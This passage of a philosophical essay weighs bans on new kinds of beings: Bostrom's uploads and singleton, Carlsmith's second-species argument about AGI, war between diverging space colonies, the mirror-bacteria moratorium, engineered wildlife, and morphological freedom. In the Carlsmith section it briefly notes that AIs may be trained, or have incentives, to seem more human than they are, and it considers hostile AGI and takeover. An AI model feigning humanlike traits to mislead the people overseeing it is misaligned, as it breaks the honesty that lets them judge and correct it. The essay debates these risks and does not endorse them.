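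But new types can arise without any mutation. Uploads who share modules may combine them in unexpected ways. An enhancement can interact with abilities a person already has. Ordinary growing up or a new idea can produce a ruthless competitor. To prevent all of this, a society might have to ban individual experimentation and enhancement, as well as any social reorganisation. Bostrom regards such a "fossilized world" as undesirable in itself.

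The ban would also come too late, because some people alive today would surely upload if they could, make many copies of themselves and give up their leisure to get ahead. Prevention would work only if those people disappeared from the population, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to make that happen. He therefore calls prevention a "non-starter" as a remedy on its own.

The arithmetic above supports him. A ban that stopped 99% of non-eudaemonic agents would reduce their starting share from 1% to 0.01%, which would delay the takeover by about 95 years. Reducing their growth advantage from 5% to 1% would delay it by about 368 years, and removing the advantage would prevent it. So unless a ban stays almost perfect forever, it is better to change which agents succeed than to reduce how often the wrong type appears.

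Bostrom thinks a ban can make sense when it requires fairly little sacrifice, is ethically acceptable, and prevents clear and specific harms. His example is a law against building powerful AIs whose goals are hostile to human values. In the terms used here, that is still a kind-based rule, since it concerns a being's design. But it targets the feature that makes the being dangerous, and it would allow a friendly digital mind.

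### Taxes, subsidies and the singleton

His preferred remedy is to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic kinds of mind. People would still outsource where the returns were greatest, and the authorities could set the tax high enough for eudaemonic agents to thrive. He would not eliminate non-eudaemonic agents, since many would be harmless and some very useful. Unconscious robots that owned property, for instance, could leave eudaemonic agents with a smaller share of wealth but more wealth in total.

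One might think that people who value consciousness and play would simply pay for them. Bostrom gives three reasons why a free market may not be enough:

- Powerful non-eudaemonic agents might rob the others, either openly or by getting governments to pass unfair laws.
- Eudaemonic agents, or their offspring, may lose their original values over time. He suggests "safety pacts", in which agents appoint someone they trust to reverse changes they would not have approved of.
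- The survival of eudaemonic life is a public good. A million people might all want it, but each would leave somebody else to contribute to what he calls a "eudaemonics conservation fund".

A tax on outsourcing would be easier to administer than the subsidy, because outsourcing is an action that inspectors could observe. For the subsidy, officials would have to decide which minds are conscious and which activities are worthwhile, and a mind with no inner life would have a financial reason to appear conscious. If the officials were wrong, they might tax a strange but conscious kind of being out of existence without banning it.

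Bostrom also argues that only a singleton could make such a policy last. If one country taxed efficient minds to pay for poetry, neighbours who cared only about production would grow faster and overtake it. Other countries might stop supporting their poets early because they expected the same outcome. A singleton has no outside competitors, so it could give up some productivity without being overtaken.

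His singleton could take many forms, from a democratic world government or a stable alliance of leading powers to a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could even be a shared moral code that ensured its own enforcement. It could allow experiments and intervene later if something turned malignant, whereas Goertzel's AI Nanny would have to stop novel developments in advance. This works only if the singleton notices the problem in time and is still strong enough to act.

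Assadi names three conditions that could each stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination between several powers, and a strong advantage for defence over attack. Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broad enough to cover the world government and perhaps a stable agreement between powers. A defensive advantage does not require a singleton, because a community that nobody can conquer can survive even if it is inefficient. But this advantage would protect only what the community already holds. Faster-growing agents could still take everything that nobody owns yet, including most of the universe, so the loss of opportunity that worries Bostrom would remain.

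Assadi gives a way to estimate the chance that competition wins, but no estimate of his own. If competition is sure to win when all three conditions are missing, its chance of winning is at least the chance that all three are missing. Someone who gives each condition a 50% chance of being missing, given that the ones before it are missing, gets 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. To get below 1%, each of those chances would have to be about 20%. If competition wins, the result is a future that almost nobody would have chosen, though it need not be as bad as Bostrom's scenarios.

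The remedy, a singleton, could also be worse than the problem. Bostrom warns that it would reduce some risks but might increase others, such as the risk of a global and permanent oppressive regime. In *What is a singleton?* (2006), he notes that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. Even if his argument about evolution is correct, he treats whether anyone should promote a singleton now as a separate question.

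### The second-species argument

A much shorter argument for keeping certain minds from arising appeals to relative power. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith presents it in the opening essay of his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. The argument is that artificial general intelligences (AGIs) would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and that this is scary. He sometimes adds that "chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans".

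Carlsmith likes this argument as a way to explain the risk in two sentences, but he calls it "very far from airtight logic". It supports a ban only if one also assumes that the new species would want things that conflict with human interests, that nobody could reliably prevent this, and that stopping such minds altogether would be better than making them carefully. The argument also applies only to minds more powerful than ours, so it gives no reason to bar an upload of ordinary ability or a synthetic organism that thinks no more than a plant does.

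An important flaw in the comparison with chimpanzees is that they did not design humans, whereas people would build the AGIs, as Carlsmith points out when he compares AGIs to aliens. Builders have some chance to choose what a new mind wants, but this is a good reply only if they can also check whether they have succeeded. Carlsmith warns that people will train AIs to seem human, and that the AIs may have incentives to appear more human than they are.

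Carlsmith also thinks the conflict story leaves out too much. He contrasts two documentaries. In *My Octopus Teacher*, a filmmaker patiently befriends a wary octopus. *Grizzly Man* is about Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers living among bears he loved, until one killed him and his girlfriend. Carlsmith thinks Treadwell was right to see the bears as fellow creatures, even though they did not return his feelings. Similarly, an AI might be conscious and also trying to kill you, so the danger it posed wouldn't settle whether it had moral status.

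Supporters of a creation ban have a better argument than fear alone. If people make a powerful mind that turns out to be hostile, they may have to destroy someone whose interests matter, and they may fail. Not making it avoids both outcomes. But the same reasoning would count against having children if a child were likely enough to become a murderer, so the argument needs evidence about how likely a particular kind of mind is to be hostile.

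### Would many species mean war?

Another argument concerns space colonisation, which could split humanity into separate species. In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that colonising space would create severe threats, including war between species. The Space Review's *Not so dark skies* lists six such threats from the book, including "Alien Generation", the possibility that some branch of humanity becomes a new and superior species and colonises Earth with little concern for the people living there.

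Deudney also makes an argument about biological weapons, quoted in a review of *Dark Skies* on the Bayesian Investor blog (2023). When every side is human, anyone who releases a lethal germ risks being killed by it, but that restraint disappears once the enemies have different biology. The reviewer replies that this danger is hardly new, since smallpox devastated the peoples of the New World, and that it depends more on how fast defences improve than on how far populations diverge. Deudney's point seems to me most worrying for uploads, which no germ could infect.

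Torres (2018), in *Nautilus*, drew on Deudney's then-unpublished work to explain more fully how such wars would start. Populations on different planets would change through natural selection and, much faster, by altering their own bodies and brains. Their languages, religions and politics would diverge too. They would find it increasingly hard to understand each other's intentions, and some might doubt that the others were conscious. Without trust, each would arm itself for defence, and its neighbours would take this as preparation for attack. This spiral, known as the security dilemma, can lead to war even when everyone wants peace.

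On Earth, a government can keep the peace between people who distrust each other. Torres thinks distance would make this impossible in space, since a signal sent in 2018 to Gliese 581 d, a fairly near planet, would not arrive until 2038. Deterrence might also fail, because with billions of species, a victim could struggle to identify its attacker. Torres proposed delay rather than a ban on any species. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) reports that Torres concluded in a paper on the subject that "the longer the delay, the better".

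The astronomer Milan Ćirković disagreed with almost every step. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2018), he argued that posthumans would leave behind the aggression and territorial instincts that humans inherited from natural selection. This is his least convincing reply, because Bostrom's uploads face fierce selection even though they have no genes. Ćirković accepts that goals and ideologies could still cause conflict, but he thinks Torres must show that they would often lead to war.

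His point about defence is stronger. An army that crossed interstellar space would arrive after a very long journey, far from its supplies, to fight people who could destroy whatever it had come to take. It could exploit billions of undefended stars instead. This counts against wars of plunder, but not against a pre-emptive strike by someone who only wants to eliminate a rival, the case Torres stresses. Distance also matters much less close to home. Ćirković notes that signals within the Solar System take only minutes or hours, so it is hard to see why ordinary diplomacy couldn't reach a colony on Mars.

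Bostrom's 2004 paper contains a possible answer to the problem of policing interstellar distances. A singleton could give all its colonists a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws and require them to pass that desire on to their descendants. It could also postpone settlement until it knew how to do this reliably. The singleton would not have to send police between the stars, but it would need to control the motives of everyone who left and of every mind they ever created. That would be a very broad prohibition, even if it allowed every kind of body and culture.

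History gives only weak guidance. The Bayesian Investor reviewer finds one comparison that supports Deudney's case, which is that the people who left Africa diverged from those who stayed, and some of their descendants became powerful enough to coerce central Africa. On the other side, Britain fought its North American and Australasian colonies and their successor states for only about 11 years in four centuries. None of these people had become a new species, and all the wars in recorded history have been between humans. So war clearly doesn't require biological difference, and nobody has seen how two technologically advanced species would behave.

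Ćirković's most serious objection is that diversity would arise on Earth anyway, as people altered themselves. If diversity leads to war, he argues, the case against space settlement is also a case for suppressing diversity on Earth, by force if necessary. He finds this repugnant and points out that many of the worst atrocities in history came from attempts to impose uniformity. Torres could answer that Earth has governments able to restrain its inhabitants and that deep space would have none. But then the main danger would be the lack of a common authority, and a ban on new species would not create one.

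## When is it right to ban an organism before anyone can make it?

The case against new kinds of minds depends heavily on guesses about what they would want. A mirror bacterium would have no wants, so the case against making one rests on biochemistry, much of which researchers can check without making the organism. Bostrom's conditions for an acceptable ban, such as a clear and specific harm, fit mirror life much better than they fit digital minds.

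### What a mirror organism would be

Many molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands, a property called chirality, or handedness. In all known life, the units of DNA and RNA are right-handed, while proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids. In a mirror organism, every chiral molecule would have the opposite handedness. If it had food it could use, the organism would function as well as its natural version.

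Evolution could not turn an ordinary bacterium into a mirror one, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse every molecule at once. Somebody would have to build one, and nobody has yet. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, reports estimates that this would take 10 to 30 years. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, think a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion might succeed sooner.

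Chemists can already make mirror DNA and some large mirror proteins. The body's enzymes have trouble breaking these down, so drugs made from them could last longer. The World Health Organization calls such molecules "not a focus of concern" in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) and is concerned instead about organisms that could reproduce.

### Why natural defences might not stop it

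The main warning came from 38 scientists in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Science*, December 2024). They start from the fact that immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules. The receptors that trigger the first immune response fit molecules of the usual handedness. Later, immune cells cut foreign proteins into pieces and display them to T cells, which help other cells make antibodies. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting and don't reliably provoke antibodies.

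Bacteria constantly get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy animal's immune system usually clears them. If the immune system barely reacted to a mirror bacterium, the bacterium could multiply in the animal's tissues and perhaps kill it. Most germs need special adaptations to infect a particular host, but a mirror bacterium might not, so the same strain could threaten people, livestock and crops.

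Outside its hosts, a mirror bacterium might also escape the usual checks on bacterial numbers. Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, could not infect it. Many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to eat it, and most of the antibiotics that rival microbes produce might not work on it. Its main difficulty would be finding food, because most nutrients made by living things would have the wrong handedness. But some nutrients have no handedness, and common bacteria such as *E. coli* can live on those alone. A mirror bacterium might therefore spread even if it grew slowly, because so little would be killing it.

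Adamala and colleagues, most of whom were sceptical when they began, "cannot rule out" that a mirror bacterium would invade many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. They add that even one that infected fewer species could do irreversible harm.

They also considered making the bacterium depend on a substance not found in nature, much as Drexler proposed making replicators depend on a synthetic "vitamin". Evolution or human error might defeat this safeguard, and anyone who had the crippled strain could remove the safeguard fairly easily. Treatments might protect some people and crops, but nobody could deliver them to every wild plant and animal. Releasing mirror phages might reduce the bacterium's numbers, but the article's longer technical report, which Hanks quotes, found "little realistic prospect of averting these large and irreversible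 harms" that way.

### How the field changed its mind

Scientists had warned about mirror organisms as early as 1992, also in *Science*, but funders still supported work on them. *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, DeMarco's coverage of a panel, quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass on a 2018 workshop at the US National Science Foundation. Of the 80 or 90 synthetic-cell researchers there, he said, "not one of us thought this was a bad idea". In 2019, the foundation awarded a grant of several million dollars to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells. Ireland notes that Chinese and European funders supported work with similar aims.

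Glass later signed the 2024 warning, and Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that recipients of the 2019 grant did too. People who give up their own project have little to gain by exaggerating its dangers, so their change of mind is good evidence that they are sincere, but weaker evidence that they are right. The field agreed just as completely in 2018, and the signatories now think it was wrong, so outsiders should give more weight to the biology than to the number of signatures.

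The 38 scientists recommended that nobody be permitted to do research with the goal of creating mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to pay for it. Support grew quickly:

- In February 2025, participants at a conference called the Spirit of Asilomar signed a statement, quoted by Ireland, that opposed creating mirror life unless later research "convincingly demonstrates" that it would not pose severe risks.
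- In June 2025, scientists, ethicists and security experts discussed the problem at the Institut Pasteur in Paris. Cuéllar and colleagues say that the two meetings brought support from hundreds of people for developing safeguards. They add that a German government committee on biological safety examined the 2024 analysis independently and supported its key findings.
- UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further in 2025 and recommended a precautionary global moratorium.
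- On 5 February 2026, WHO published its questions and answers, which describe catastrophic harm as plausible and the benefits as few.
- On 9 March 2026, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers published a brief. In the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, they call the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high", and propose a global forum to agree on "red lines".

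None of these documents is legally binding. Several American funders have said they will not support the creation of mirror life, but the British research funder UKRI has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. In February 2026 Ireland saw no sign of a moratorium from the major scientific bodies, and Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told him this was disappointing because a promise not to do research that leads directly to mirror life seemed "a simple ask".

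The Russian-language article *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (kz24.news) reports that specialists met at the National University of Singapore on 28 September 2026. It also reports that *The Economist* had urged countries to agree not to fund mirror organisms and to monitor orders for unusual biochemical ingredients.

### Would immune systems and drugs really fail?

Some scientists think the warning underrates how well immune systems and medicines could fight mirror organisms. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, the biochemist David Perrin says that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He adds that several common antibiotics don't depend on handedness, and that chemists could make mirror versions of others fairly easily. He expects mirror organisms to be far less virulent than the drug-resistant germs that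 already evolve or jump from animals to people.

Ordinary bacteria provide some evidence for his first point. The anthrax bacterium has a coat made from an amino acid of the "wrong" handedness, and a vaccine based on that coat produced antibodies that helped immune cells swallow the bacteria. This kind of antibody response doesn't need T cells. According to *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, mammals would therefore have some defence against mirror bacteria, but the stronger response, which needs T cells, would probably fail, and relying on the weaker one for survival would be unwise.

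Uzoigwe (2025), in *Reflecting on chiral chimeric cancer and microbes*, makes the bolder claim that mirror bacteria would be easy targets for the complement system, a group of blood proteins that attack microbes. Part of this system is always active. It sticks to chemical groups found on almost any cell, whatever their handedness, and the body's own cells carry a protective factor that turns it off. Ordinary germs survive by using enzymes to disable it, but a mirror germ's enzymes would have the wrong shape to do this.

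The argument is ingenious, but it is a hypothesis that the paper does not test on mirror bacteria. *Microbial Primer*, a short 2026 introduction to the subject, also says that parts of complement might still work. But it adds that the body normally produces more of these defences after its alarm receptors detect an invader, and those receptors would probably miss a mirror one. So the disagreement is partly about whether a constant low level of defence could clear a growing infection by itself, which nobody has measured.

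The critics' case is weaker on drugs. WHO accepts that a few existing antibiotics might work against mirror bacteria, but most depend on the handedness of their targets. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* supports this with simulations in which the drugs bound less well to mirror versions of their targets. Perrin may be right that chemists could make mirror antibiotics, but factories would have to produce them in huge quantities, the bacteria might become resistant, and nobody could use the drugs to treat a whole forest.

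The molecular biologist Andrew Ellington told *Scientific American* ("Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn") that a mirror bacterium would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and wouldn't survive well. He was also unconvinced by an alarm raised so long before the technology exists. Adamala and colleagues agree that food would be a problem, so the dispute is over whether escaping predators would make up for it. That is very hard to settle in a laboratory, because the answer could differ between a pond, a field and a cow.

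The critics have shown that catastrophe is far from certain, but the original authors never claimed it was certain. To refute the case for a ban, the critics would need to show that the risk is extremely small, that the damage would be limited, or that mirror bacteria would be very useful. By the error-cost threshold, even someone who puts the danger at only 2% should support the ban if a disaster would be more than 49 times as bad as banning a mirror bacterium that would have been harmless. Perrin's claim about virulence is therefore the most important. If mirror bacteria would be no worse than ordinary drug-resistant germs, ordinary laboratory rules could be enough.

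More data would help both sides. Fady says it shouldn't be hard for a funded laboratory to check whether immune systems would detect mirror bacteria. His centre offers grants for experiments that don't bring anyone closer to making them.

### Where should the forbidden research begin?

Drexler complained that there is no natural stopping point between ordinary research and dangerous machines. Mirror biology seems to have one, because mirror bacteria could multiply, unlike mirror molecules. Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38 authors and a co-founder of a company that studies mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are the reverse.

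A ban on only the finished mirror bacterium would come too late, because once somebody had done nearly all the work, others could take the last step in secret. Adamala and colleagues therefore want to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell. They also suggest considering a system to monitor purchases of some mirror ingredients. They recommend no new restrictions on making other mirror molecules for research and medicine, and they want most work on synthetic cells of ordinary handedness to continue.

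The hardest case is the ribosome, the part of a cell that reads genetic instructions and assembles proteins. A mirror ribosome could make useful mirror proteins in bulk without a living cell, but it would also be a major step towards a mirror organism. WHO says that some scientists regard making one as a red line. Fady would rather nobody made one, but he could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell. Oehm wants the line drawn some distance short of disaster, so that a small breach doesn't put the world at risk.

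Banning earlier steps toward an organism is safer but blocks more useful research. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* describes a project to assess these steps, and the project's researchers say that no established mechanism exists for deciding which to restrict. Cuéllar and colleagues warn that some scientists may want to protect their own research, so scientists alone should not decide. By contrast, Gérard Escher of GESDA, a Geneva foundation concerned with future science, argued in a debate covered by GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) for clear, narrow red lines rather than sweeping global frameworks that try to anticipate every danger.

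A carelessly worded ban could even outlaw parts of nature. Participants at a US National Academies workshop noted that some amino acids of the less usual handedness already occur in living things. Bacterial cell walls contain them. A rule against "mirror molecules" would cover these amino acids, but limiting the rule to reproducing organisms made entirely of mirror molecules would avoid this problem.

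### Why the ban is narrower than a ban on synthetic life

A ban on mirror life covers a whole kind of organism and treats it as a threat by default. Even so, five features make the ban much easier to defend than a rule against synthetic organisms in general.

First, its supporters can explain how the harm would happen. Immune receptors, cutting enzymes and phages all depend on molecular handedness, which a mirror bacterium would reverse. The reversal that defines the banned kind also makes it dangerous, whereas "synthetic" describes only an organism's origin. If supporters didn't have to explain the harm, the threshold could justify banning almost anything, because somebody can always imagine a small chance of an enormous disaster.

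The second feature is irreversibility. If a mirror bacterium established itself in soil and seawater, nobody could recall it. An unnecessary ban would cause a delay, but lifting it would be easy by comparison. This is also why the ban covers making the organism, not just releasing it. A laboratory accident could let it escape, and a single success would show others that it could be made. A RAND strategy summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* warns that containment might become impossible with the first successful experiment.

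Third, the ban still allows most related research, which preserves most of the benefit. The best practical reason to make mirror bacteria is that they could produce mirror molecules for drugs, but WHO thinks advances in chemical synthesis could meet that need without them. The main loss is a scientific achievement that some people very much wanted.

Fourth, the ban could be lifted if there were compelling evidence that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers. Researchers can gather some of this evidence by testing mirror molecules on cells and animals, but the standard is hard to meet. Good results in mice and humans would be weak evidence of safety for frogs or wheat, and the authors don't specify how much evidence would be enough or who should judge it. They do want the controls reviewed regularly, but mainly because science may open up new ways to create mirror life, so these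 reviews are more likely to extend a ban than to end it.

The last feature matters most when comparing mirror life with the other kinds of being that a defensive ban might cover. Nobody has shown that bacteria have interests. If the 38 scientists are wrong, some researchers will have lost a project and some patients may wait longer for a drug, but the ban won't have prevented a worthwhile life.

The 2024 warning goes a little beyond this reasoning, because it covers "mirror bacteria and other mirror organisms". A mirror mouse would presumably have interests if an ordinary mouse does. It might also be much less dangerous than a bacterium, since it would breed slowly and starve on most natural food. Any mirror microbes living in it would still be a serious problem. Adamala and colleagues concentrate on bacteria and say only that many of the same considerations might apply to other forms. The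 difference has no practical importance yet, since building even a mirror bacterium would exceed anything biological engineers have achieved, but it would matter if lawmakers copied the broader wording into a permanent law.

### Does the same reasoning apply to engineered wildlife?

At its World Conservation Congress in October 2025, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and conservation groups, considered a much broader class of organisms, genetically engineered wild species. IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025), a motion at the congress, proposed a halt until a later congress voted to end it. Unlike the mirror-life proposal, which would forbid making the organism even in a sealed laboratory, the motion called for contained research to continue. It also allowed vaccine research, but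 not the release of vaccines designed to spread by themselves through wild populations.

The 2025 IUCN World Conservation Congress adopted a policy on synthetic biology. In the accompanying resolution, IUCN (2025) calls for additional precautionary safeguards for releases of genetically modified wild organisms into natural ecosystems, which implies that some releases may go ahead. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, a coalition that favours responsible research, welcomed the policy but said it was "not a blanket endorsement of synthetic biology" (*Outcome Statement IUCN World Conservation Congress 2025*, 2025).

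The argument against mirror bacteria does not transfer well to genetically engineered wild organisms as a class. That class includes both a tree that resists an imported fungus and a mosquito with a gene drive, a genetic device that passes itself on to more than its normal share of offspring. The two share no mechanism of harm. The tree might spread slowly enough for foresters to remove it, while the gene drive could spread through a whole population. A moratorium on the class would treat them alike because both are genetically engineered.

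Delay is also riskier with engineered wildlife than with mirror bacteria, where only the decision to go ahead risks something irreversible. The Outreach Network says more than a million species are at risk of extinction, and supporters of the policy hope that engineering could save some that conservationists can't protect in any other way. If a species dies out during a moratorium, lifting the moratorium won't bring it back. Because waiting can also be irreversible for wildlife, irreversibility alone does not favour a ban.

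The proposed moratorium also had a weaker condition for lifting it, a vote by members. They could consider evidence, but they could also keep the halt in place for other reasons, such as a belief that people shouldn't redesign wild animals at all. Some conservationists sincerely hold that belief, and it is a serious moral view. But it is about which forms of nature are acceptable, so calling a halt based on it a safety measure would hide the disagreement.

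Some of the reasoning still applies to organisms that can spread without further human help, especially if no one could remove them afterwards. The motion's exception for self-spreading vaccines reflects this concern. A rule based on the ability to spread this way would be conduct-based and could apply at the point of release. It would cover the gene drive but leave many engineered trees to ordinary review. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic Biology* refers to such an approach, in which governments take precautions over the field release of "synthetic life, cell or genome".

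The mirror-life ban is based on molecular handedness rather than on whether natural defences can control a microbe, because nobody could test that in a mirror bacterium without first making one, which would be too dangerous. Researchers can study an engineered tree in a greenhouse or an engineered mosquito in a cage, and if it turns out to be dangerous they can usually destroy it before it spreads. Regulators therefore have much less reason to judge those organisms by kind.

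## Does morphological freedom protect radically enhanced humans from a ban?

A ban on radically enhanced humans would stop living people from changing themselves, whereas a ban on mirror bacteria restricts only the researchers who hoped to make them. Many of the people affected would object that their bodies are nobody else's business. The most developed version of this objection is morphological freedom, the claimed right to modify one's own body or to refuse modification. It is a good defence for an adult who wants to change, a much weaker one for parents who want to alter a future child, and almost no defence for someone whose new body would endanger other people.

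### Sandberg's derivation

The philosopher Max More seems to have coined the term "morphological freedom". Writers usually cite his 1993 article *Technological Self-Transformation*, though a glossary compiled by More (2001) dates the term to April 1992. He defined it as "the ability to alter bodily form at will", and had in mind methods ranging from ordinary surgery to nanotechnology and uploading.

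That is an ability rather than a right, and a government could forbid people to use it. Sandberg (2001), in *Morphological Freedom*, a talk he later published as a book chapter in 2013, argued for a right by deriving it from more familiar ones:

1. Everyone has a right to life, which means that others may not prevent them from surviving.
2. Everyone has a right to seek happiness, because there is little point in being free to live if the life has no chance of being happy.
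3. Both rights require freedom. People have to act in order to survive, and they have different ideas of happiness. Even people who share a goal disagree about how to reach it, so they need room to try different approaches.
4. Freedom requires a right to one's own body, because anyone who can threaten a person's body can make that person obey.
5. Someone's happiness may depend on changing their body, whether by dyeing their hair or by changing their sex. Freedom and the right to one's body therefore imply a right to modify it.

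He extends the last step to the brain. If freedom of thought implies freedom of brain activity, forbidding changes to the brain's structure keeps people from states of mind they could otherwise reach.

The fifth step is the most doubtful. A homeowner's right to keep out burglars doesn't by itself entitle them to add ten storeys. Sandberg can also appeal to the freedom to pursue happiness, but some people's happiness may depend on driving fast or keeping a tiger, and governments restrict both when they endanger the neighbours. His derivation shows that a ban on enhancement needs a justification, but leaves open whether one could succeed.

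Sandberg's position seems to have softened. In 2001 he held that it is never acceptable to overrule someone's morphological freedom. In a later chapter, *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body*, he wrote that other moral duties limit this freedom, and that calling it a right does little to settle those limits until someone explains what the right is based on. He took three possible foundations from the philosopher Patrick Hopkins. If the right rests on autonomy, it does not cover changes that undermine autonomy. If it rests on people's interests, it excludes nearly any permanent loss of mental ability. If it rests on the idea that human nature is to change oneself, people may change anything except their capacity to change.

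All three limits concern the change's effects on the person who makes it. Supporters of a defensive prohibition usually justify it by the danger to everyone else, so they need to rely on the duty not to harm others.

### A right to be left alone

Morphological freedom is a negative right, which means that it forbids interference but doesn't oblige anyone to help. In Sandberg's example, others may not stop a person from getting green skin, but they don't have to pay for it. A negative right is enough to oppose a ban, since a ban is a form of interference.

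Morphological freedom also forbids forcing people to change. Sandberg thought protection from coercive medicine was possibly the most compelling reason to accept the right. He expected laws based only on fear of new treatments to lose support as the treatments became familiar. A rule that protected both people who wanted a treatment and people who refused it would keep its supporters.

A shield could violate this half of the right too. If its operators found radically enhanced people already living, they might return them to ordinary human form instead of killing them. That would be milder, but it could still be a terrible loss. Sandberg describes how the engineer Kevin Warwick, who received a simple transponder implant in 1998, came to feel that certain machines were part of his body, and felt a loss when the implant was removed. Someone who had lived for decades with an extra sense or a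 far better memory would presumably lose much more. The right also counts against giving existing adults, without their consent, a built-in desire to obey the law, which Bostrom suggested a singleton might give to space colonists.

Sandberg's other main argument is that centralised powers "broadcast error". Suppose 1,000 people face a decision about a new treatment, and each decision has a 1% chance of being wrong. If they decide separately, about ten will choose badly. If an official decides for all of them, there is a 99% chance that nobody suffers and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The average number of victims is ten either way, so the fact that officials make mistakes isn't enough to support the argument. Sandberg adds that people have little recourse against a central power, and that policymakers are tempted to adjust policies to benefit themselves. People who choose separately can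 also learn from the ten who chose badly.

A shield that decided which bodies to permit would be an extreme example of such a power, since its mistakes would affect everyone and nobody could move to a country with different rules. But the argument depends on individuals' mistakes affecting mainly themselves. That is true of someone who turns their skin green, but someone who altered their gut to host a new, highly infectious microbe could make a mistake that affects a whole society, just as a government could.

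### Disability and the pressure to be normal

Sandberg illustrates the danger of central power with a health official who wants to save money. New treatments can restore function to many disabled people, so the official makes the treatments compulsory. Many would welcome a cure, but others have made their disability part of who they are and would experience the order as an attack on their dignity. Sandberg thought forbidding forced treatment would not protect them enough, because the official could still denounce them as irresponsible. He wanted the law to prevent discrimination against people with unusual bodies, which requires more of others than leaving those people alone.

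Some critics think morphological freedom should be more than a negative right. In his later chapter, Sandberg reports Gregor Wolbring's objection that a merely negative right is ableist, because the most able people tend to set the standards and can leave everyone else behind. He also reports Dale Carrico's argument that genuine consent requires trustworthy information and perhaps a guaranteed income and universal healthcare. Sandberg regards this mainly as a dispute about how societies should share their resources. When there is a ban, that seems right, since free healthcare doesn't help someone who is forbidden to have the treatment. When there is no ban, the conditions these critics describe determine who can actually use the freedom.

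Heather Bradshaw and Ruud ter Meulen's *A Transhumanist Fault Line Around Disability* (2010) identifies a deeper disagreement between Hughes and Sandberg over whether disabled people are obliged to enhance themselves. Sandberg hoped that transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, would find a natural ally in the disability movement. If some transhumanists think that people ought to accept improvements, disabled people have reason to be wary of the alliance. Sandberg notes that a duty to move towards posthumanity would be incompatible with morphological freedom, because it would make refusing to change a moral failure.

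Disabled people also have reason to fear a defensive ban based on a fixed idea of the normal body. Neil Harbisson, who is colour-blind, has an antenna attached to his skull that turns colours into tones. Todd Huffman implanted a magnet in a fingertip and can feel the fields around motors and electric cables. Sandberg distinguishes such extensions, which add a new ability, from enhancements, which improve an existing one. He thinks foreseeable enhancements will stay within the limits of the species because evolved designs are hard to improve, whereas any magnetic sense is far outside the human range because humans never had one. A law against exceeding that range could therefore forbid Huffman's implant but not apply to a dictator with an ordinary body.

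### Altered motives and dangerous bodies

Sandberg confined his 2001 argument to informed, consenting adults. He set aside mentally ill people, "pre-persons" such as embryos, and deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems. He reasonably pointed out that every ethical system has hard cases, which do not refute its general principle. But people designing a defensive ban would worry most about some of the cases he set aside.

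Consent may not mean much when a treatment changes a person's motives. Suppose a soldier agrees to a treatment that removes his compassion. He is satisfied afterwards, but he has lost the part of himself most likely to object. Sandberg's argument about freedom of brain activity seems to cover the treatment, and an autonomy-based right might cover it too if the soldier could still reason about his aims. Neither gives other people any reason to think he is safe. The right would not excuse anything he did later, and it is hard to see why it should protect a treatment he took to kill more easily.

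In a survey that Sandberg cites, between 35% and 54% of students were willing to enhance traits such as reflexes, memory or mathematical ability, but only 13% would enhance their empathy and 9% their kindness. Most people may therefore leave alone the traits closest to their identity, which is somewhat reassuring. But the survey asked about becoming kinder, not crueller, and a defensive ban would be aimed at rare exceptions. The problem would be worse with uploads that could repeatedly edit their own motives.

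Morphological freedom does not protect people who use it to hurt others. Zoltan Istvan, who ran for US president as a transhumanist, took a Transhumanist Bill of Rights to the Capitol in 2015. It grants the freedom "so long as it doesn't hurt anyone", as quoted by the Center for Genetics and Society. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) similarly argues that a liberal democracy should normally restrict the freedom only when someone abuses it to harm another person. Under this conduct-based rule, a person could become very strong or very clever without asking permission.

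However, Bostrom makes an exception for anyone who intends to create, or become, a being so capable that it could take over the planet, alone or with a few others like it. He thinks the creator would have to ensure that the being had humane inclinations and no psychopathic tendencies. For example, the programmer of a superintelligent machine should have to make a strong case that launching it would be safer than not launching it. So one of the best-known defenders of morphological freedom accepts something close to threat by default for the most powerful beings. His exception depends on what a being could do, so it would apply equally to a machine and to a person who had enhanced themselves.

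Most of the difficult cases fall between harmless changes, such as green skin, and abilities that would let someone conquer the planet. A person who thought three times as fast as anyone else could do more damage than most people, but so can a surgeon or a pilot. Hughes's proposal to license dangerous abilities in machine minds would suit such people better than a ban.

### Can the right protect someone who does not exist yet?

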